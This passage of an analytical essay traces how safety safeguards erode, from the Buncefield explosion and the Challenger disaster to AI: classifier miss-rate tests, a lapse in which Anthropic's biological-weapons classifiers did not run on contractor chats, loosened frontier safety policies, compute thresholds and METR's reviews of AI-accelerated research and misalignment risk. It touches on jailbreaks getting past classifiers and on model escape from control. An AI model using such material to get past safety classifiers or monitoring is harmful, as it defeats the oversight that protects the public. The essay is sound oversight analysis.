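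*Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), the regulators' account, describes how both safeguards failed. The gauge stuck soon after 3 am, when the tank was about two-thirds full. The switch did not work, and petrol started to overflow at about 5.37. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded at 6.01. The explosion injured 43 people and started a fire that burned for days. Nobody died, probably because few people were nearby so early on a Sunday.

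The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, when the tank returned to service after maintenance. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, but this didn't repair the underlying fault. The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in its working position. The people who installed and operated the switch didn't understand what the padlock was for and left it off, so the switch stayed disabled after a test.

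The depot was handling more fuel than before, and its staff had little control over the flow from two of the three pipelines. Independent auditors had checked its management systems, but the weaknesses remained.

### What is known about bypasses and overdue tests

Companies rarely publish how often they bypass a protective function or postpone its tests, so there is little field data. The Health and Safety Executive's *Out of Control* (2003) analysed 34 incidents that involved control systems. It traced 15 percent to operation and maintenance and another 20 percent to changes after the plant had started up, so about a third arose after engineers had finished the original system. Because the analysis covered only incidents, it doesn't show how many plants had the same faults without one.

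Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected nearly 100 British offshore installations, not only ones that had suffered an accident. It found large differences in how well companies maintained safety-critical equipment. HSE thought companies could improve a great deal through better planning and training, without major capital spending, which suggests that at least some of the decay came from inattention rather than an unaffordable standard.

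In September 2009, BP's auditors found 390 overdue maintenance jobs on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded the following April and killed 11 people. This doesn't prove that overdue maintenance caused the explosion. False positives can lead people to disable a safeguard. The rig's chief electronics technician later testified that its general alarm did not sound automatically because managers didn't want false alarms to wake the crew at night.

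Even a short bypass can cancel most of the benefit of good equipment. The reactor's shutdown function in the earlier example has an average failure probability of 0.00175 if engineers test it every year. If staff also bypass it for 1 percent of the year, or 88 hours, it cannot work during those hours, and the probability rises to about 0.0117. The function drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1, though its certificate would still list SIL 2, and the accident rate becomes nearly six times what the company tolerates.

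### Rasmussen: drifting towards the limit

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered a general explanation for such lapses in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He described everyday work as moving within three limits, beyond which the company fails because costs are too high, staff can't cope with the workload, or an accident happens. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, so both keep moving the work towards the point where accidents happen.

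People feel pressure from costs and workload every day, but they often can't see how close they are to an accident. Having several layers of protection makes this harder to see, because a team that skips a test notices no effect as long as the other layers work. Each team may relax its own safeguard and rely on everyone else's.

If Rasmussen's account is right, protection will weaken most where cost pressure is high and lapses have no immediate effect, and a major accident will follow from many ordinary decisions by different people rather than one gross error. Vicente and Christoffersen (2006) compared these predictions with the contamination of the water supply in Walkerton, Ontario, which killed seven people in 2000. They found a good match. Budgets had been cut, monitoring had weakened, and the local water utility had followed poor practices for years.

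This is a weak test because the researchers chose a town where a disaster had already happened. A stronger test would measure cost pressure at many plants, predict which safeguards will decay, and check those predictions several years later. The theory is also hard to refute without a way to measure how close a plant is to the limit. If a plant under heavy pressure has no accident, a supporter can always say it hasn't drifted far enough yet.

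### Vaughan: how a warning becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a different mechanism in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after rubber seals called O-rings failed to contain hot gas in a booster rocket. Engineers had first found a damaged O-ring after a flight in 1981. When they found more damage on later flights, they analysed it, decided the remaining safety margin was sufficient, and came to expect such damage. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*.

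In December 1982 NASA moved the space shuttle's booster joint into its most critical class. In 1985 it imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until engineers had dealt with the problem. The responsible manager waived the constraint for each later flight, so launches continued even though the joint remained in the strictest tier.

An inspector following Rasmussen would look for shortcuts that save money or effort. Vaughan found that NASA's staff mostly followed the agency's procedures and believed the shuttle was safe to fly, so an audit for broken rules would have found little. A list of repeated waivers would have revealed the problem.

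Later evidence gives Vaughan's account some support. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and investigators found that NASA had again come to treat a known defect as acceptable.

Experiments support part of the mechanism. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk than people who didn't, apparently because they treated each near miss as evidence of safety. But an hour-long experiment can't show how an organisation's standards change over years, and two disasters at one agency are too few to establish how common the process is elsewhere.

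### Tiers that held or became stricter

American aviation regulators moved a threshold in the opposite direction from the banking law. Small commuter airliners with 30 seats or fewer used to fly under lighter rules than larger ones. After several fatal commuter crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration decided in 1995 to apply the main airline rules to scheduled flights on planes with ten or more seats. Some companies still avoided those rules by staying below a seat limit. By the early 2020s, for example, JSX was selling seats to the public on 30-seat jets that flew under charter rules, though manufacturers had designed the jets for more passengers.

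Medical regulators have also moved products into a stricter tier. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received thousands of reports of injuries from surgical mesh implanted through the vagina to treat pelvic organ prolapse. In 2016 it moved this mesh from Class II to Class III, its strictest class, which required manufacturers to show that the mesh was safe and effective. In 2019 the FDA ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling it because they had not done so.

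A US nuclear reactor's licence limits how long the plant may run while a safety system is out of service. For an emergency diesel generator, the standard limit was 72 hours, after which the operator had to shut the reactor down. Leaving a safety system unrepaired therefore costs the company money within days, instead of saving money until an accident happens. Regulators later extended the generator limit to as much as 14 days at many plants, after calculating that the added risk was small.

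American nuclear companies also watch each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect every plant, and its ratings affect what a plant pays for insurance. One company's accident could turn the public against all of them, so each has a reason to want strict inspections of the others. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s, though better equipment and training also contributed.

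These arrangements did not prevent every lapse. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone an inspection by about six weeks. When the plant shut down, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

Regulators in aviation, medicine and nuclear power had advantages that bank supervisors lacked. A plane crash or an injured patient is hard to hide, whereas SVB did not have to count its paper losses against its capital. The aviation and medical regulators could also tighten a tier without a new law. In nuclear power, some lapses have automatic consequences, so an inspector doesn't need the confidence to act alone. These differences are plausible explanations, but nobody has tested them by comparing many tiers. The aviation and medical regulators also tightened the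 rules only after people had been hurt, which is too late when the harm is irreversible.

### Why the record exaggerates failure

Governments investigate banks that collapse and plants that explode, but they rarely spend months finding out why a similar plant next door ran safely for 30 years. Without that comparison, investigators may blame an explosion on something that is just as common at safe plants. For example, overdue tests at nine of ten plants that exploded don't explain the explosions if nine in ten safe plants have overdue tests too.

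The Challenger accident shows how much uneventful cases can add. Before the launch, engineers debated whether cold weather damaged the O-rings, but they looked mainly at flights with damage, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The pattern became clear only when the presidential commission that investigated the accident included the flights without damage. Only three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees Fahrenheit or above had damage, compared with all four of the colder ones.

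Hindsight also affects investigations. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to the SVB review acknowledges that the review was written quickly and with the benefit of hindsight. In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2023), Bowman objected that internal supervision staff had prepared much of the work and that other board members could not contribute. When she became responsible for supervision, she ordered the new review, which the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* presents as more objective. Her review also has an obvious potential bias, since she favours higher thresholds.

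No study appears to give a general rate of tier erosion, such as the share of safeguards that stop working each year. To calculate one, researchers would have to list every site in a tier, follow them for years, and record improvements as well as lapses. The bunching studies get around part of this problem because every bank must file reports, whether or not it fails, but they measure whether banks avoid a threshold, not the state of the safeguards above it.

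Since the early 2000s, Norway's offshore safety regulator has collected yearly test results for equipment such as fire detectors and emergency shutdown valves from the companies it oversees. The results include installations where nothing went wrong, so a rising share of failed tests could reveal a decline before an accident does.

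## Checking whether AI safety tiers are weakening, and keeping them in force

An AI developer can track a classifier the way Norway's regulator tracks shutdown valves, by running the same tests on every version and counting all the failures. The record has to include both the harmless requests the classifier blocks and the dangerous ones it allows. If a new version blocks fewer harmless requests, it may have become better at recognising danger, or the developer may have set it to block less.

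### A test for erosion

To find out which, the developer can run the old and new versions on the same set of harmless and dangerous requests, then compare their false positives and false negatives.

| Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer | The same or fewer | The safeguard has improved |
| Fewer | More | Protection has weakened in exchange for capability |
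| The same or more | More | Protection has weakened and users have gained nothing |
| More | Fewer | The safeguard has become stricter |

Suppose the test set has 10,000 harmless requests and 2,000 dangerous ones. The old version of the classifier blocks 400 of the harmless requests and misses 10 of the dangerous ones. The new version blocks 60 harmless requests, a fall of 85 percent. If it still misses 10 dangerous requests, it is better. If it misses 40, the miss rate has risen from 0.5 to 2 percent, and the developer may have reduced refusals just by raising the score at which the classifier blocks a request. To check, the developer can adjust the new version until it also blocks 400 harmless requests and count the misses again. If there are now fewer than 10, the classifier has improved, and the developer has used the improvement to reduce refusals.

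A weaker safeguard may still be worth having. Suppose a service receives a million harmless biology requests and 20 dangerous ones a year, and each wrong block costs a user $5 worth of time. The second version in the example saves users $170,000 a year and lets through 0.3 more dangerous requests. The change is worthwhile only if an answered dangerous request does less than about $570,000 of harm on average. A cooking app would easily meet that condition, but one successful biological attack could do far more harm than that.

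The test needs many dangerous examples, because a classifier that misses one dangerous request in 100 still has a 5 percent chance of catching all 300 in a test. The examples go out of date as attackers invent new jailbreaks, so the developer should keep a copy of the old classifier and run both versions on new attacks too.

Anthropic's second-generation classifiers were probably an improvement on the first. Refusals of real requests fell by about a third, and testers found serious vulnerabilities at roughly a quarter of the earlier rate. But the second-generation vulnerability rate is based on a single vulnerability, and the two designs did not face identical attacks because testers adapt to the system they are testing.

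Fable 5's biology update of August 2026 can't be placed in the table because Anthropic published no miss rate. Anthropic said the new classifier allows more of the probably harmless requests that had been blocked as a safety margin. With a narrower margin, the classifier will also catch fewer dangerous requests that look safer than they are, unless it has become better at telling the two kinds apart, as Anthropic says it has.

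A count of blocked requests would miss a second change. At launch, Opus 4.8 answered the biology questions that Fable 5 could not, but by August the stronger Opus 5 was answering them. The test should therefore measure how much help an attacker gets, whichever model provides it.

### Eleven months without a classifier

A classifier that passes its tests protects nobody if it isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025, when the company first released models with these classifiers, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in August 2026. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively revised its rating of the risk from known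 chemical and biological weapons.

Contractors are fewer and easier to identify than members of the public, so the danger was probably lower than the number of chats suggests. But the models were in the strict tier for all eleven months, and anyone who read the published refusal and miss rates would have thought the safeguard covered them.

A developer should therefore also measure *coverage*, the share of traffic that a safeguard actually checks. If a classifier catches 99 percent of the dangerous requests it checks but runs on only 95 percent of traffic, the system catches 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 percent, and misses about 6 percent instead of 1 percent.

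Process engineers find this kind of hidden failure with proof tests. AI developers could do the same by sending a few known dangerous requests through every product and every group of accounts each month. With such tests, Anthropic would have discovered the gap within weeks. They take very little effort because the system can keep running.

### How developers have revised their rules

Developers can also weaken a tier openly, by rewriting the policy that defines it. These changes are easier to check than classifiers because the companies publish them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of every revision since 2023, usually with a reason. The table lists some of the main changes at three companies.

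| Date and company | Change | Company's reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three | Short deadlines led to rushed tests | Looser |
| February 2025, Google DeepMind | Recommended security levels for dangerous capabilities, and an approach to deceptive models | Some capabilities need stronger protection than others | Tighter |
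| April 2025, OpenAI | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The rival's release may have changed the overall risk | Looser |
| May 2025, Anthropic | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and jailbreaks are a likelier route to misuse | Looser |
| September 2025, Google DeepMind | New threshold for harmful manipulation, and reviews of some large-scale internal use | Internal use can also be dangerous | Tighter |
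| February 2026, Anthropic | No unconditional promise to hold back models that lack adequate safeguards, but regular risk reports | A company that stops alone lets less careful rivals set the pace | Looser on stopping, tighter on reporting |
| April 2026, Anthropic | An independent trust can request outside review of the risk reports | None given in the log | Tighter |
| May 2026, Anthropic | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | To match the actual threat better | Unclear |
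| July 2026, Anthropic | AI-research threshold does not apply if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI makes it much faster than it would otherwise be | The threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration | Looser |

The May 2025 change came eight days before Anthropic first applied the stricter security standard, to Claude Opus 4. Before the change, the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that its main worry was many people getting unguarded access to a model, which a universal jailbreak would be more likely to cause than a theft would. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it a year earlier. Because of the timing, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had reconsidered the threat or had found that it couldn't meet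 the old standard in time.

In 2024, Anthropic doubled the interval between rounds of tests after acknowledging that it had finished one round three days late. It said the delay had produced better tests. A longer interval may well improve each test, but it also leaves more time for a model to gain dangerous abilities between tests.

The largest change was the February 2026 rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new risk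 reports give outsiders more to examine, but they don't reduce the risks they describe. The duty to stop also now depends partly on what competitors do.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have clauses about competitors. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that before using its exception, it would confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Each clause is defensible, since one company's restraint achieves less if a rival releases the same capability without safeguards. But together, the clauses mean the least careful leading developer can give the others a reason to relax their safeguards.

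Anthropic's rule for revising its safety policy has also become slightly looser. The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the 2024 policy, which required Anthropic to publish a revision before it took effect. The July 2026 version allows Anthropic to publish a revision on the day it takes effect.

### Thresholds based on training computation

Some laws classify models by the amount of computation used to train them, to avoid relying on a developer's judgement. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its developer must assess and reduce the risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later training such as reinforcement learning. A developer can calculate this number before testing the model, and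 has less room to argue about it than about a capability.

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. A fixed computation threshold therefore becomes looser without anyone changing it, whereas inflation makes a fixed dollar threshold for banks stricter.

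Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining figures on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes him as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less", and calls this very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computation. If smaller clusters are enough to train dangerous models, inspectors have to watch many more sites.

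Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations, since the post said only "most". In that case Anthropic still counts as a frontier developer in California and has to publish a safety framework. But the law requires a report only on each new frontier model, so Anthropic would not have to publish one for models below the threshold, including some that were the best available when they came out. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it probably covers more of them.

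If California instead lowered its threshold every year to keep pace with a sixfold annual gain, the threshold would fall from 10^26 to about 5 × 10^23 in three years and cover many ordinary models that no one considers dangerous. Computation works better as a first filter, followed by capability tests. European law allows for this by letting the European Commission put a model that falls below the threshold in the stricter class based on its capabilities. The Commission can also change the threshold as training methods improve. In California, a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027.

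Another candidate is *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of its first stage of training. More efficient training methods lower the loss, so developers couldn't get around a limit on it just by training more efficiently. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on a series of such limits, combined with other measurements. Each company would wait at a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

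Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss has drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to break into a network. A limit on loss would need capability tests alongside it, as a limit on computation does.

### The EU's high-risk duties

A rule can also protect people less than its text suggests if it starts late. Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as the safety components of power and water supply, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into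 products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

The first group gets 16 more months and the second gets 12. The definition of high risk stays largely the same, so the change delays the safeguards without raising the threshold. The reason for the delay has some merit, since a company can't easily prove that it meets an unfinished standard. But the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Every month of delay therefore adds to the number of exempt systems and gives companies a reason to launch early.

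### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

Hansen noticed with KPTI that the people who most need a safeguard are often those who most want to turn it off. A dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense suggests the same can be true of AI customers.

In a January strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put terms allowing "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. It would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

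On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to give up either exception. He argued that the best current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He also wrote that, as far as Anthropic knew, the exceptions had not hindered the military's use of its models. Sean Parnell, the department's chief spokesman, wrote the same day that the department had no interest in either use. He said it wanted Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

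On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the agreement also reflected limits on domestic mass surveillance and a requirement for human responsibility in the use of force.

The department had a serious argument about who should decide, since elected governments and courts answer to the public for the use of force and a software supplier doesn't. But a system may not work well enough for every lawful use, and Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was largely about reliability.

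One dispute doesn't show how high-stakes customers behave in general. The cyber security agencies that advise power stations and dams took the opposite position and told operators to keep language models out of safety decisions. But the dispute does show how expensive a powerful customer can make it for a developer to keep a limit, especially when a competitor is ready to take the contract. A developer should expect the strongest pressure for exemptions to come from the deployments where a failure would do the most harm.

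### What METR could and could not check

Outside reviewers can resist some of this pressure if they can see the evidence. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic several times in 2026. How much it could see and how much it could publish varied between reviews.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise it. Outside review can therefore change what a company publishes.

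The October review was more limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, so they could judge whether its reasoning was sound but not whether the safeguards worked as Anthropic described. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the safeguards. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but it did neither.

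For the November assessment, METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. This matters for Anthropic's tiers because its policy moves a model into the strictest class if the rate of progress doubles, AI plausibly causes much of the increase, and further acceleration seems likely.

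METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

This access let METR correct Anthropic's public account. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version and described a factor above 2 as plausible. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July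 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The measurement is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. When the plausible range extends well above a threshold, a cautious developer would treat the threshold as crossed, as OpenAI did when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Crossing the threshold also affects outsiders' access. Under Anthropic's policy, a heavily redacted risk report must get a public outside review once a model has crossed it. Below the threshold, Anthropic has to arrange a review only if the independent trust requests one, and that review may stay private. Anthropic narrowed the threshold's definition on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the August report.

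In its November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. That may be true, in which case withholding it would serve safety, but it also prevents anyone else from checking the central estimate. METR did publish a table of what it had seen but could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

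Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computation between capability and safety work, before METR had reached a conclusion. Without that check, outsiders can't confirm that a company that promised more safety work has moved resources to it. Anthropic's own *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the allocation of computation among three measurements the public needs.

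METR took no payment for this work but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose access later if it criticised a company's redactions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees a more basic problem than access. She argues that talk of "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could prove false. Her objection applies less to misuse classifiers, because an outsider could check their miss rates and coverage today if a company allowed it.

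### A maintenance procedure

A tier needs upkeep after the developer sets it up. This takes staff time, so it makes most sense for the strict tier, where a lapse would do the most damage.

One named person should be responsible for the tier. At Anthropic this is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves development and release decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, and receives reports of violations. A demand like the Pentagon's would therefore reach someone outside the sales team. But the officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is good enough, so staff need a way to report problems without going through either. Anthropic lets employees report violations anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

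Every exemption should have an expiry date, after which the safeguard comes back on automatically. The 72-hour limit on running a nuclear plant with a broken generator worked much like this. NASA's waivers for the shuttle's booster joint also lasted only one flight, but the manager who granted them could grant another. A second renewal should therefore need approval from someone who doesn't depend on the project's schedule.

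Staff should record every time they override or switch off a safeguard, and repeated entries should trigger an investigation. At Buncefield, the fuel gauge stuck 14 times in just over three months before the December explosion. A rule that took a tank out of service after three identical faults would have stopped the filling long before then. Anthropic has promised to disclose noteworthy departures from its described safeguards, even temporary ones, usually in the next risk report. Its *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on thresholds that have changed since the previous report. These reports come out every three to six months, so the company also needs an internal log that people read much more often.

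A log contains only the lapses that somebody notices, so the developer also needs a fixed set of tests, like the yearly equipment tests whose results Norway's offshore regulator collects. For an AI system, staff should run the tests on every route into the model, every month and after every change. Someone outside the team that trains the classifier should keep the dangerous examples used in the tests. Otherwise the examples may end up in the training data, and the classifier will pass without getting better at recognising new attacks.

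Outside reviewers should be able to run the same tests and read the log. They should have the right to publish miss rates and coverage, even if the company keeps the test questions secret. American nuclear plants already accept inspections by their industry's own institute. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third-party review of whether it followed its own procedures, but this would not reveal a badly chosen threshold because it doesn't cover the policy's results. Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several organisations, which would make it harder for the company to avoid criticism by dropping one of them.

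Finally, nobody should loosen a threshold as part of a decision to release a model. When a finished model is waiting, the losses from each week of delay are obvious, and it is easy to find a good argument for a looser rule. A developer could require that looser thresholds apply only to models whose training starts after the change, while stricter ones could take effect immediately. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard in May 2025, but the exclusion would not have applied to Claude Opus 4.

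US federal agencies must normally publish a new rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, except when the rule relieves a restriction. The delay gives companies time to comply, which they don't need when a rule becomes looser. A safety tier does need a delay when it is loosened, so that people who might be harmed by the change have time to object.
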